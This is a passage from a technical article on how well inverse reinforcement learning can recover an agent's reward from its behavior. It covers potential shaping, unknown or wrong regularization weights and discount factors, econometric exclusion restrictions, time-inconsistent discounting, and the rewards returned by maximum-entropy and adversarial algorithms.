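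The two kinds of noise can produce the same behavior. With two actions and ε = 0.5, an epsilon-greedy agent takes its better action 3/4 of the time, just like the entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1. If an observer knows that the agent is epsilon-greedy, they can infer that heading for B is better, but not by how much. Someone who believes that it is entropy-regularized with λ = 1 would calculate a gap of 1.10 from the same record, but the precision of that number comes from the assumption about the noise as much as from the data.

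Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when a person compares pairs of short sequences of behavior. If the person always prefers the sequence with the higher total reward, even unlimited comparisons leave at least the scale of the reward unknown. If the person instead makes mistakes that follow the softmax rule, with more mistakes when the totals are close, the error rates determine the reward of every possible transition. They caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

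*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how the standard models perform when the observer assumes the wrong form for the agent's policy. The model of a perfect maximizer is not robust to any misspecification. With the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent applies the softmax rule to ordinary Q-values, the observer still infers a reward with the right optimal policies under many kinds of misspecified noise. This observer always infers that the most frequent action in a state is the best one, so the inferred optimal policy is right for any agent that takes its best action most often, including the epsilon-greedy agent above.

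The entropy-regularized model lies between these two. Its agent most often takes the action with the highest soft Q-value, which includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. The agent may therefore favor an action that leads to a state with many equally good options, even if another action would earn more reward.

### An unknown weight is an unknown unit

Divide both soft Bellman equations by λ:

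Q(s,a)/λ = r(s,a)/λ + γ E[V(s')/λ | s,a]

V(s)/λ = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The weight now appears only as a divisor of r, Q and V. If r/λ stays the same, so do Q/λ, V/λ and the policy. An agent with reward r and weight 1 therefore behaves like an agent with reward 10r and weight 10. In the economists' version, multiplying the payoffs and the taste shocks by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged.

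An observer who doesn't know λ must therefore allow every reward of the form

c log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a], with any c > 0 and any v.

This adds one free number to the existing n, unless the agent chooses uniformly at random. A constant reward explains that agent's behavior at every λ, so changing c produces no rewards that shaping doesn't already allow.

One outside fact can fix the unit of reward. In the two-state example, moving from A and then staying in B is worth λ log 3 more than staying in A and then moving, under every feasible reward. If the observer knew that this difference was worth 11 dollars to the agent, λ would have to be about 10 dollars. Knowing the dollar value of a single action would not generally be enough, because shaping can change the reward of a single action.

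An unregularized agent's behavior cannot reveal the scale of its reward, because multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Cao and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who study such an agent in several carefully chosen environments and recover a state-only reward up to a shift and a scale. The scale stays unknown however many environments they use. Cao and colleagues can determine it only because they assume the observer knows λ.

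### A wrong weight

Suppose next that the true weight is λ but the observer assumes cλ. The observer picks some function v and reports the reward cλ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a]. The true reward is λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a]. Multiplying it by c and subtracting it from the reported one leaves

reported reward = c r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s') | s,a], where Φ = v − cV.

The mistake has multiplied the reward by c and otherwise done nothing that shaping could not have done anyway.

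A wrong λ is harmless for many purposes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the fact that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, by expected discounted reward, exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and a positive scale factor. A wrong λ preserves that order, so they count the entropy-regularized model as robust to any error in its weight, and the Boltzmann-rational model as robust to any error in its temperature. This robustness is unusual, since they conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is in general highly sensitive to mistakes in the model of the agent, and that mild mistakes can lead to very large errors in the reward.

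The scale does matter if someone later combines the reward with a weight from another source. If the observer of the two-state agent assumes λ = 2 instead of 1, the inferred gap is 2 log 3 = 2.20 instead of 1.10. An agent trained on this reward with λ = 2 heads for B 75% of the time, as the original did, but one trained with the true weight of 1 heads for B 90% of the time. The scale also matters when weighing one person's reward against another's, or against a cost in dollars.

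This assumes that λ is the same in every state, but a driver might choose carefully at junctions and almost at random in parking lots. If the true weight is 2 in one state and 1 in all others, an observer who assumes 1 everywhere will infer advantages half their true size in that state and correct advantages in the others. No single factor c corrects this error, and the inferred reward can rank policies in the wrong order.

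### The same agent at several temperatures

One policy leaves n numbers free, so an observer might look for a second policy from the same agent. Suppose the observer sees the two-state agent at λ = 1 and again at λ = 0.5, with the same reward, discount factor and transition probabilities. The agent heads for B 75% of the time at λ = 1 and 90% of the time at λ = 0.5, which looks like new evidence.

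Observing the agent at a second temperature λ does not reduce the shaping freedom. The shaping term Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s') | s,a] depends on γ and P but not on λ, so adding it to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged at every λ. If one reward explains the agent's behavior at both temperatures, so does every shaped version of it, and the n values of Φ remain free. The same holds even if the agent is observed at every temperature. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the policy determines the reward up to the same transformations for every positive regularization weight.

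An observer who knows both weights can predict the second policy from the first. All the rewards that are feasible at λ = 1 are shaped versions of each other, so they all lead to the same policy at λ = 0.5. The three rewards in the earlier example all make the agent head for B 90% of the time once λ is halved, even though they seemed to describe very different agents.

The equations show what the observer does get. Let π₁ and V₁ be the policy and soft value at λ₁, and π₂ and V₂ those at λ₂. Subtracting the two formulas for the soft advantage removes the reward:

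λ₁ log π₁(a|s) − λ₂ log π₂(a|s) = D(s) − γ E[D(s') | s,a], where D = V₂ − V₁.

The observer can solve this for D, the change in soft value between the two temperatures. But adding Φ to both V₁ and V₂ does not change D, so D places no constraint on V₁ or V₂ individually.

If the observer doesn't know the weights, they can learn only the ratio of the weights from the two policies. The log-odds of heading for B are log 3 in the first policy and log 9 in the second, which is twice as much, so the second weight must be half the first. The observer can't learn the size of the weights, because multiplying the reward and both weights by the same number changes neither policy.

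Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Policies at two known regularization weights in a fixed environment rule out exactly the same rewards, so combining them does not reduce the ambiguity.

### The data needed at low and high temperatures

With a finite record, λ matters because it determines how precisely the observer can estimate the advantages. The two-state example shows roughly how large the effect is. The figures that follow are our own calculation, not a published result.

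Suppose that the observer knows λ and sees N visits to state A. Let p be the probability that the agent heads for B. The observed share of such choices has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The quantity of interest is the gap between the two soft advantages, λ log(p/(1 − p)). Its derivative with respect to p is λ/(p(1 − p)), so the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

λ / √(N p(1 − p)).

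For this to be 0.1, the observer needs about λ²/(0.01 p(1 − p)) visits. The reward is fixed, so the true gap is 1.10 in every row of the table.

| λ | Probability of heading for B | Visits needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 59,000 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 980 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 280 |
| 1 | 75% | 530 |
| 2 | 63% | 1,700 |
| 10 | 53% | 40,000 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent almost never takes the worse action, so the observer needs many visits to see it. The figure of 59,000 is somewhat optimistic, because a record of that length contains the action only once on average and has about a 37% chance of not containing it at all. In that case, the estimated gap is infinite and the formula for the standard error is no longer reliable. The observer needs about 177,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once.

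At λ = 10 the observer sees both actions often, but the agent chooses between them almost evenly, because the gap of 1.10 moves the probability less than three percentage points away from 50%. An error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the estimated gap by 0.4. In this range, doubling λ roughly quadruples the number of visits needed to estimate the gap to the same precision.

For this gap, the observer needs the fewest visits, about 275, when the regularization weight λ is about 0.46. The agent then takes the better action about 92% of the time. That percentage is the same for any gap between two actions, because the λ that requires the fewest visits is always about 0.42 times the gap.

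A real problem contains gaps of many sizes, so no single λ suits all of them. At λ = 0.5, an agent takes an action that is worse than the best one by 5 about once in 22,000 visits. Similarly, watching a competent driver reveals a good deal about which routes the driver prefers but very little about how bad it would be to drive off a bridge. Observing the agent at a second temperature can improve the estimates of the advantages, because very bad actions appear more often at high λ and small gaps can be measured more precisely at low λ. Even perfect estimates, however, would leave the n free numbers undetermined.

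### Other ways to reward randomness

In general, a regularized agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty Ω(π(·|s)), where Ω is convex and smaller for more even probabilities. The entropy bonus corresponds to Ω(m) = λ Σₐ m(a) log m(a). Another choice is half the sum of squares, Ω(m) = ½ Σₐ m(a)².

Two papers appear to conflict on whether the reward is still identified up to shaping when the regularizer is not entropy. Rolland and colleagues state that their identification results hold for any regularizer that is differentiable and strongly convex (curving upward at least as much as some fixed parabola). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that identification up to shaping is a consequence of entropy regularization and can fail for other regularizers. Their counterexample is the sum of squares,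 which is differentiable and strongly convex.

This counterexample has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With entropy and λ = 1, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time, and the observer can recover the reward difference of 2 from the log-odds. With the sum of squares instead of entropy, the agent takes the better action every time. If d is the difference in reward and m is the probability of the better action, the agent maximizes dm − ½(m² + (1 − m)²), and setting the derivative to zero gives m = (1 + d)/2. A difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 75%, so the observer can recover the difference. But the probability reaches 100% at d = 1 and can't rise further, so differences of 1, 2 and 200 all produce the same behavior.

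Rolland and colleagues' argument works as long as every action has positive probability. They write the policy as a function of the Q-values and then invert that function to recover the Q-values, up to a constant in each state. If all the probabilities are positive, the inversion is valid and leads to

r(s,a) = G(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a],

where the observer can calculate G from the policy and the regularizer. For entropy, G(s,a) is λ log π(a|s). For the sum of squares it is π(a|s) − ½ Σ π(b|s)², with the sum over all actions b. V is arbitrary in both cases, so n numbers are free and the ambiguity is again potential shaping.

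The inversion fails for an action with zero probability, because many Q-values give that probability. The equation for that action becomes an inequality, and lowering the action's reward by any amount leaves the policy unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 covers both cases. Without safety constraints, the feasible set consists of the rewards given by the formula above, with any reduction allowed in the rewards of unused actions. Without a regularizer, G is zero and the theorem gives the cone from the beginning of this section, with these reductions as the slacks.

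A regularizer guarantees identification up to shaping, whatever the true reward, if it keeps every action in use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition, that the regularizer's slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. Shannon entropy meets this condition, and so does relative entropy, which measures the distance from a default policy. The sum of squares and the sparse Tsallis entropy don't meet it, and some researchers choose the latter because it lets the agent drop bad actions. For the last two regularizers, Rolland and colleagues' conclusion still holds whenever the observed policy uses every action, which the observer can check directly.

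### Safety constraints

A constraint on the agent's behavior can have the same effect even if the agent uses every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider agents that must keep the expected discounted total of some safety cost within a limit. In their example, an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1 again chooses between rewards of 0 and 2, but a rule lets it take the second action at most 75% of the time. Without the rule it would take that action 88% of the time, so with the rule it takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the rule calculates a reward difference of log 3, or 1.10, instead of 2. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference would produce the same behavior.

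The general reason is that a binding constraint acts like a penalty on the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a strictly convex regularizer, the constrained agent behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward is r minus a non-negative multiple of the safety cost (provided that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly). In the example, the penalty is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90 per use of the second action. The agent's behavior determines the reward minus the penalty, up to potential shaping, but not the size of the penalty. If the agent stays strictly within the limit, the penalty is zero and the behavior again determines r up to potential shaping.

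## What happens when the discount factor is unknown or wrong

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues holds for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. An observer can therefore choose any γ, as well as any function v, and explain the policy perfectly with the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a].

If the observer puts no restrictions on the reward, behavior alone reveals nothing about γ.

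The log-policy reward (v = 0) fits the policy at every γ, but for any other v, the reward usually changes with γ. An unknown γ therefore adds one free number to the existing n, provided the agent's actions affect which state comes next. γ determines how the agent trades present against future reward, whereas λ only sets the unit of reward.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2. Applied economists usually respond by assuming a discount factor. Most studies pick one between 0.9 and 0.99, according to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, although studies that estimate it often report lower values.

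### A wrong discount factor that fits perfectly

In the two-state example, the agent heads for B three times in four, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose that the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state. As before, the soft values of the two states then differ by exactly r(B) − r(A), so the log-odds of heading for B are γ times this gap:

log 3 = γ (r(B) − r(A)).

An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a reward gap of 2.20 instead of 1.22. A lower discount factor gives the next state less weight, so B's reward must be higher for the agent to choose B three times in four. Every row of the following table fits the observed policy exactly. The last column shows the behavior of an agent that learns from the inferred reward but has the true discount factor of 0.9.

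| Assumed γ | Inferred reward gap | Heads for B when γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 99.995% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 1.11 | 73% |

The assumption of a state-only reward rules out only γ = 0, because an agent that ignored the future would then have no reason to prefer either action. In this small example, the assumption also lets the observer conclude correctly that B is better, despite getting the size of the gap wrong.

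### Exclusion restrictions

To learn γ from behavior, economists look for something that changes an agent's future without changing its present reward. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare's prescription drug insurance. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of additional drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and 100% between $2,510 and $5,726. Filling a given prescription presumably has the same immediate reward at two spending levels in the 25% range. A forward-looking patient who nears $2,510 late in the year cuts back before reaching it, whereas a patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing it.

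Abbring and Daljord turn this idea into an equation in which γ is the only unknown. They first set the reward of one reference action, the anchor action, to zero in every state, which leaves exactly one feasible reward for each γ. The equation then comes from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that two particular state-action pairs have the same reward or rewards that differ by a known amount.

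Suppose that staying has zero reward in both states of the two-state example. Moving then has a reward of (log 3)/(1 − γ) in A and −(log 3)/(1 − γ) in B. If the analyst knew that these rewards differed by 21.97, γ would have to be 0.9. If the analyst assumed instead that they were equal, no discount factor would fit. The unrestricted model can fit any data, but an exclusion restriction such as equal rewards can conflict with the data.

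Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction is generally not enough to determine γ, though economists had often assumed it was. Under a mild condition, the discount factors that solve the equation are isolated, and only finitely many lie outside any neighborhood of 1, but there can be more than one. In an example with three states and two actions, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. Several values can fit because an agent's response to a change in its prospects can come from a low γ and a large difference in future value or from a high γ and a small difference, and the size of the difference itself depends on γ.

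At most one discount factor fits if a single use of the reference action erases the effect of the previous choice. Replacing a bus engine does this, since the new engine is fresh whether the superintendent kept or replaced the last one. If erasing the effect takes ρ consecutive uses of the reference action, at most ρ discount factors fit. An analyst studying bus engines would still need an exclusion restriction, such as two engine conditions with the same running cost today but different risks of wear.

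Magnac and Thesmar had already shown how to obtain a single γ with a different restriction. They consider two plans in which the agent takes different actions now and the reference action next, and assume that the difference in value between the plans is the same in two states. With the data from the three-state example, their restriction would give γ = 0.31. But this difference includes future rewards, and Abbring and Daljord argue that analysts can rarely judge whether it is the same in two states. It is easier to judge whether the immediate reward for filling a prescription is the same in October as in June.

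### Shape restrictions and changes over time

Hao and colleagues use assumptions about the shape of the reward function that economists already make for other reasons. For example, a farmer's payoff from a crop should rise with its market profitability (monotonicity), or each additional unit of something should add less to the payoff than the one before (concavity). Hao and colleagues don't need to fix the reward of any action in advance.

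For a given γ, the policy leaves n numbers undetermined, so assuming n independent linear equations about the reward is enough to determine it, provided they don't duplicate what the policy already reveals. One more equation then gives a condition on γ alone. Hao and colleagues show that this condition is a polynomial equation of degree at most n, so it has at most n solutions unless the polynomial is zero for every γ. Homogeneity, the assumption that scaling certain inputs scales the payoff in proportion, provides equations of this kind. Monotonicity and concavity provide inequalities, which usually give a range for γ rather than a single value.

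They apply the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For a group that plants corn after corn about 40% of the time, monotonicity in profitability puts the annual discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole range is below the values most studies assume, which is evidence against the usual practice. But this evidence depends on monotonicity and on the assumed model of the farmers, which requires the analyst to know the distribution of the taste shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by the economists Norets and Tang that every discount factor fits again if the analyst leaves this distribution almost unrestricted.

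Behavior that changes as a deadline approaches also provides information about the discount factor γ. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers a firm that decides each period whether to repair a machine. The rewards and transition probabilities stay the same, but repairs may become more or less valuable as the firm's contract nears its end. Subtracting the log-odds of repair at one date from the log-odds at another, for a machine in the same condition, cancels the immediate reward and leaves γ times a change in future value. The analyst cannot separate these two factors with only two dates. A third date provides a second such product, and the soft Bellman equation links the two changes in value, so the analyst can solve for γ.

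In Liu and Lin's example with two machine conditions, the probability of repairing a machine in good condition rises from 25.2% to 27.2% and then to 33.6%. With these figures and the corresponding ones for a worn machine, the equations return γ = 0.80, the value Liu and Lin used to generate the probabilities. The analyst doesn't need to know what the machine is worth after the last date. But if the choice probabilities are the same at every date, as they are for an observer who sees one unchanging policy, all discount factors fit.

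Observing several agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also reveal that the assumed discount factors are wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that if the observer assigns wrong discount factors to entropy-regularized agents, either no reward explains all their policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two agents, a reward could explain all the policies only under a small set of discount factors.

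### Which mistakes an observer can afford

Suppose that the observer assumes a discount factor γ̂ and transition probabilities P̂, picks a function v, and reports the reward given by the formula. Write Ê for an average under P̂, and let V be the agent's true soft value. Subtracting the true reward from the reported one gives

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s') | s,a] + γ E[v(s') | s,a] − γ̂ Ê[v(s') | s,a], where Φ = v − V.

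The first two terms are potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy in the original environment. The last two cancel if the observer's γ and P are correct. Otherwise, they can act as an extra reward for reaching some states rather than others. Since v can be any function, even a tiny error in γ or P can make this extra reward arbitrarily large.

For instance, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9, but the observer of the two-state agent assumes 0.89 and picks v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −1,000. The resulting reward explains the observed policy exactly at γ = 0.89. At γ = 0.9, it contains an extra reward of 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10 each time the agent chooses to go to B or stay there. An agent that optimizes this reward with the true discount factor makes that choice about once in 7,300 steps, instead of three times in four.

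Skalse and Abate call a model of the agent robust to a mistake if every reward that explains the observed policy under the mistaken model ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The model must also pass this test when it is correct, and it must be able to produce every policy that the observer might see. They prove that the entropy-regularized model is robust to a wrong λ but to no other mistake.

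A weaker standard requires only that the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong γ fails this standard too, unless the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. A wrong P also fails it. Their argument about P uses S'-redistribution. For example, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for an action's two possible outcomes average 0 if the observer thinks the outcomes are equally likely, but they average 20 if the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49.

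They also measure how wrong the inferred reward can be on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 is the largest possible distance. Even the smallest mistake in γ or P makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance they describe as very large.

These worst-case results require an extreme choice of v. An observer who reports the log-policy reward never uses γ or P, so a mistake in either does no harm as long as the reward is used in the original environment with the agent's own discount factor. More generally, if the values v(s) lie within a range of width M, a mistake of 0.01 in γ changes the difference in reward between reaching one state and reaching another by at most 0.01M. The practical effect of a wrong γ therefore depends on which feasible reward an algorithm picks.

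Knowing the agent's discount factor does not help if someone later uses the reward with a different one. Suppose a financial adviser infers a reward that explains an impatient client's spending, then uses it to find the best plan for a more patient person. Other rewards explain the spending equally well, and the adviser cannot tell which is right. Skalse and Abate prove that, whenever the two discount factors differ and actions affect the next state, some of these rewards are at the maximum distance from each other under the new discount factor.

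### Agents whose preferences change with time

People often seem to discount in ways that no single γ can describe. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows the weight on a reward t steps ahead to be any function d(t) between 0 and 1, with d(0) = 1. Exponential discounting is d(t) = γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have found to fit people's behavior better, is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k.

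Only exponential discounting is temporally consistent, meaning that the agent never changes its ranking of two reward sequences just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate give an example of inconsistency in which an agent considers joining a gym. Buying a membership has reward −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterward 30, and going home 0. With the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), buying and then exercising is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

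"Optimal" then has at least three meanings. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent plans as if its preferences would not change, so it buys the membership but goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three agents behave the same way.

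Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each agent that applies the softmax rule to the agent's own value estimates. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an unlimited future. The noisy naïve and sophisticated policies determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, again with one free number for each state before the end. The modified shaping term has no simple formula, so the observer has to calculate it backward from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate do not determine the exact ambiguity for the resolute agent.

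An observer may be unable to infer from behavior what a person would do with consistent preferences. Suppose that a noisy naïve agent at temperature 1 buys the membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. The rewards above explain this exactly, but so does a reward of 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 would exercise under the first set of rewards, because −16 + 0.99 × 30 is positive, but would buy the membership and go home under the second. The observer therefore cannot tell from the behavior whether the person is failing to follow a worthwhile plan or just likes buying memberships.

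This happens in almost every environment with a bounded horizon. Skalse and Abate prove that if some choice of action affects the chance of reaching a later state before the end, then every reward has an alternative that produces the same noisy behavior but different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The result holds whenever the agent's weight on the next step, d(1), differs from γ. If d(1) equals γ but later weights differ, the problem can still arise in some environments.

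Economists often use a simpler model of present bias, which multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor on top of exponential discounting. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that, for sophisticated agents with this bias, exclusion restrictions usually identify both discount factors. But the estimates tend to be imprecise, because such restrictions poorly capture preference reversals like the one at the gym.

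## Which reward the learning algorithms return

The harm from a wrong discount factor depends on the function v behind the inferred reward, and the user of a learning algorithm rarely chooses v. The algorithm has to return a single reward, but the policy leaves the n values of v free, so something other than the data must determine them. Sometimes this is an explicit criterion, such as a preference for small rewards, but often it is the form of the model or the optimizer's random starting point. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, review the rules in use and find no general consensus on which feasible reward to choose.

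### A close fit and a wrong reward

A numerical experiment by Cao and colleagues shows what happens when an algorithm has no explicit rule. They randomly generated an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, along with a true reward, and computed the optimal policy for λ = 1 and γ = 0.95. They gave the algorithm this policy and the transition probabilities exactly, so there was no sampling error. The algorithm then searched for a reward r and a function v that minimize

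Σ [ π(a|s) − exp( r(s,a) + γ E[v(s') | s,a] − v(s) ) ]², with the sum over all states and actions.

The exponential is the softmax rule written in terms of r and v, so the sum is zero exactly when r is feasible and v is its soft value. There are 60 unknowns (50 rewards and 10 values) but only 50 equations. r and v can change together in ten directions without changing the sum, so the sum does not guide the search toward the true reward along those directions.

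Cao and colleagues ran Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, for 2,000 steps from each of six random starting points. The sum fell rapidly to nearly zero, and the fitted policy matched the true one to within errors of order 10⁻⁴, but the fitted reward and soft value were still wrong.

A faulty optimizer could also return a wrong reward, so the experiment's second arm serves as a control. Cao and colleagues added a second policy, optimal for the same reward at γ = 0.25, and used the optimizer to find one reward and two value functions that fit both policies. This gives 100 equations for 70 unknowns, and the second discount factor separates immediate reward from future value. With the same six starting points and number of steps, the optimizer recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as in the first arm.

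The optimizer fitted the policies less closely in the second arm, with errors of order 10⁻³, so a poor fit can't explain the wrong reward in the first arm. The comparison is imperfect because the optimizer's step size was 0.005 in the second arm and 0.002 in the first. But the first arm had already reached an almost exact fit, and a different step size would not have added any information about the ten free directions.

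### The maximum-entropy trajectory model

Many algorithms descend from a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assigns a probability to each whole trajectory of states and actions, in proportion to

P(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × exp( Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) ).

The analyst looks for the reward that makes the observed trajectories most probable. The horizon is finite, and there is no discounting.

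The trajectory model agrees with an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1 in deterministic environments, but generally not in stochastic ones. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both actions have a Q-value of 0, so an entropy-regularized agent gambles half the time. The trajectory model weights each trajectory by its probability times the exponential of its reward, which gives ½e² = 3.69 for winning, ½e⁻² = 0.07 for losing, and 1 for the safe action. It therefore predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of its gambles, even though the true odds of winning are even.

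The model treats random outcomes as something the agent can partly choose. It assigns them the correct probabilities only if all the states that an action might lead to have equally good futures. But if every future is equally good, the agent can compare actions only by their immediate reward.

Cao and colleagues interpret the model this way. They compare its trajectories with those of an entropy-regularized agent and find that the model implicitly assumes π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)), which amounts to assuming a constant soft value. They conclude that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the agent is myopic. An analyst who makes this assumption gets the log-policy reward, up to a constant.

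They work out the details for guided cost learning, a 2016 algorithm that fits trajectory models of this kind. If the reward may vary over time, the best fit to unlimited data is

Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s), up to a constant for each period.

The learning algorithms return the soft advantage, which equals the true reward only if, at each time step, every state has the same soft value. The returned reward reproduces the observed policy, but Cao and colleagues warn that it may not apply to agents facing different transition probabilities.

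"Myopic" is too strong for deterministic environments. Shaping adds the same total to every trajectory from a given start, provided the potential is zero at the end, so it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The model is compatible with a far-sighted agent here, but it doesn't help the analyst choose among the feasible rewards.

### Maximum causal entropy and the choice of features

Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, avoids the mistake about luck because it models the agent's choices and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the objective for a candidate reward r as the largest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve, minus the average total reward in the expert's recorded trajectories. The method chooses the r that minimizes this difference.

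With unlimited data, minimizing the causal-entropy objective is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability. With finite data, the two objectives differ by a sum of terms V(s') − E[V(s') | s,a], which measure how lucky the expert was. For example, a driver who happens to catch every green light collects more reward than their choices alone explain. These terms average to zero over many trajectories and are always zero in a deterministic environment. In a random environment, the causal-entropy objective is still convex, which makes its minimum easier to find, but the likelihood objective generally isn't.

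With unlimited data, neither objective favors one feasible reward over another, because all feasible rewards predict the same behavior. Shehab and colleagues describe maximum-entropy methods as selecting the most likely reward, but if the analyst allows every reward, all feasible rewards share the highest likelihood.

In practice, the class of rewards that the analyst searches determines which of the rewards that fit the policy the algorithm returns. *Fast Rates* proves that if the class consists of log-policy rewards, the method is the same as behavioral cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions. More often, analysts assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. In the two-state example, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an analyst might use a single feature that equals 1 whenever the agent is in B, and would find a weight of 1.22. Another analyst might use a feature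 that equals 1 whenever the agent's action leads to B, and would find a weight of 1.10. Each weight is unique and fits the policy exactly, but the analysts would disagree about whether the agent is rewarded for being in B or for taking actions that lead there.

If an analyst includes both features, with weight x on being in B and weight y on heading there, the policy determines only that

y + 0.9x = 1.10.

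The earlier answers are two points on this line. Each analyst got a unique weight by setting the other one to zero in advance.

### Adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's state-action pairs from those of a learning policy, and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Kang shows why the discriminator's output does not recover the expert's reward. With an ideal discriminator, the log-odds that a pair came from the expert equal the log of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's visit frequencies. Once the learner has matched the expert, this ratio is 1 everywhere and the log-odds are zero, whatever the expert's reward was.

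Adversarial IRL, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, builds a reward into the discriminator. It gives each transition a score

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h a shaping potential. If π is the learner's current policy, the discriminator's probability that a transition came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) ).

Training alternates between two steps. With the policy held fixed, the discriminator adjusts g and h to increase

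E[log D] over the expert's transitions + E[log(1 − D)] over the learner's transitions.

The learner then holds g and h fixed and updates the policy to increase the average of log D − log(1 − D) over the policy's own transitions. This difference equals f − log π(a|s) by the formula for D. The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximizes f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1.

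Suppose that training succeeds completely, so the learner behaves exactly like the expert and the discriminator is the best possible one. It then can't tell the two apart and assigns D = 1/2 to every transition. This requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so

f = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The ideal solution is the soft advantage, which equals the log-policy reward when λ = 1. Kang notes that economists get the same information from choice probabilities without adversarial training.

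To get a reward, the algorithm still has to divide f between g and h. If g can depend on the action and transitions are deterministic, every h is possible. Each h gives its own g through the formula from Theorem 1, with h in place of v, so g could be any feasible reward. Training doesn't favor any division, so the result depends on the design of the networks and their starting weights. Making g depend only on the state removes this freedom in some deterministic environments, including the two-state example, where g is 1.22 higher in B than in A.

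When transitions are random, there may be no choice of g and h that gives the ideal score, log π(a|s), on every transition. The score f contains h(s'), which varies with the state the agent reaches, but log π(a|s) doesn't depend on that state. The two can match on every transition only if h is the same for all possible outcomes of each action. Adversarial training can also settle on a poor solution or fail to converge, and then f needn't equal the expert's soft advantage even in a deterministic environment.

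### Algorithms that prefer small rewards

IQ-Learn, a 2021 algorithm by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, dispenses with the discriminator and searches directly over Q-functions, each of which determines a soft value V_Q and a reward

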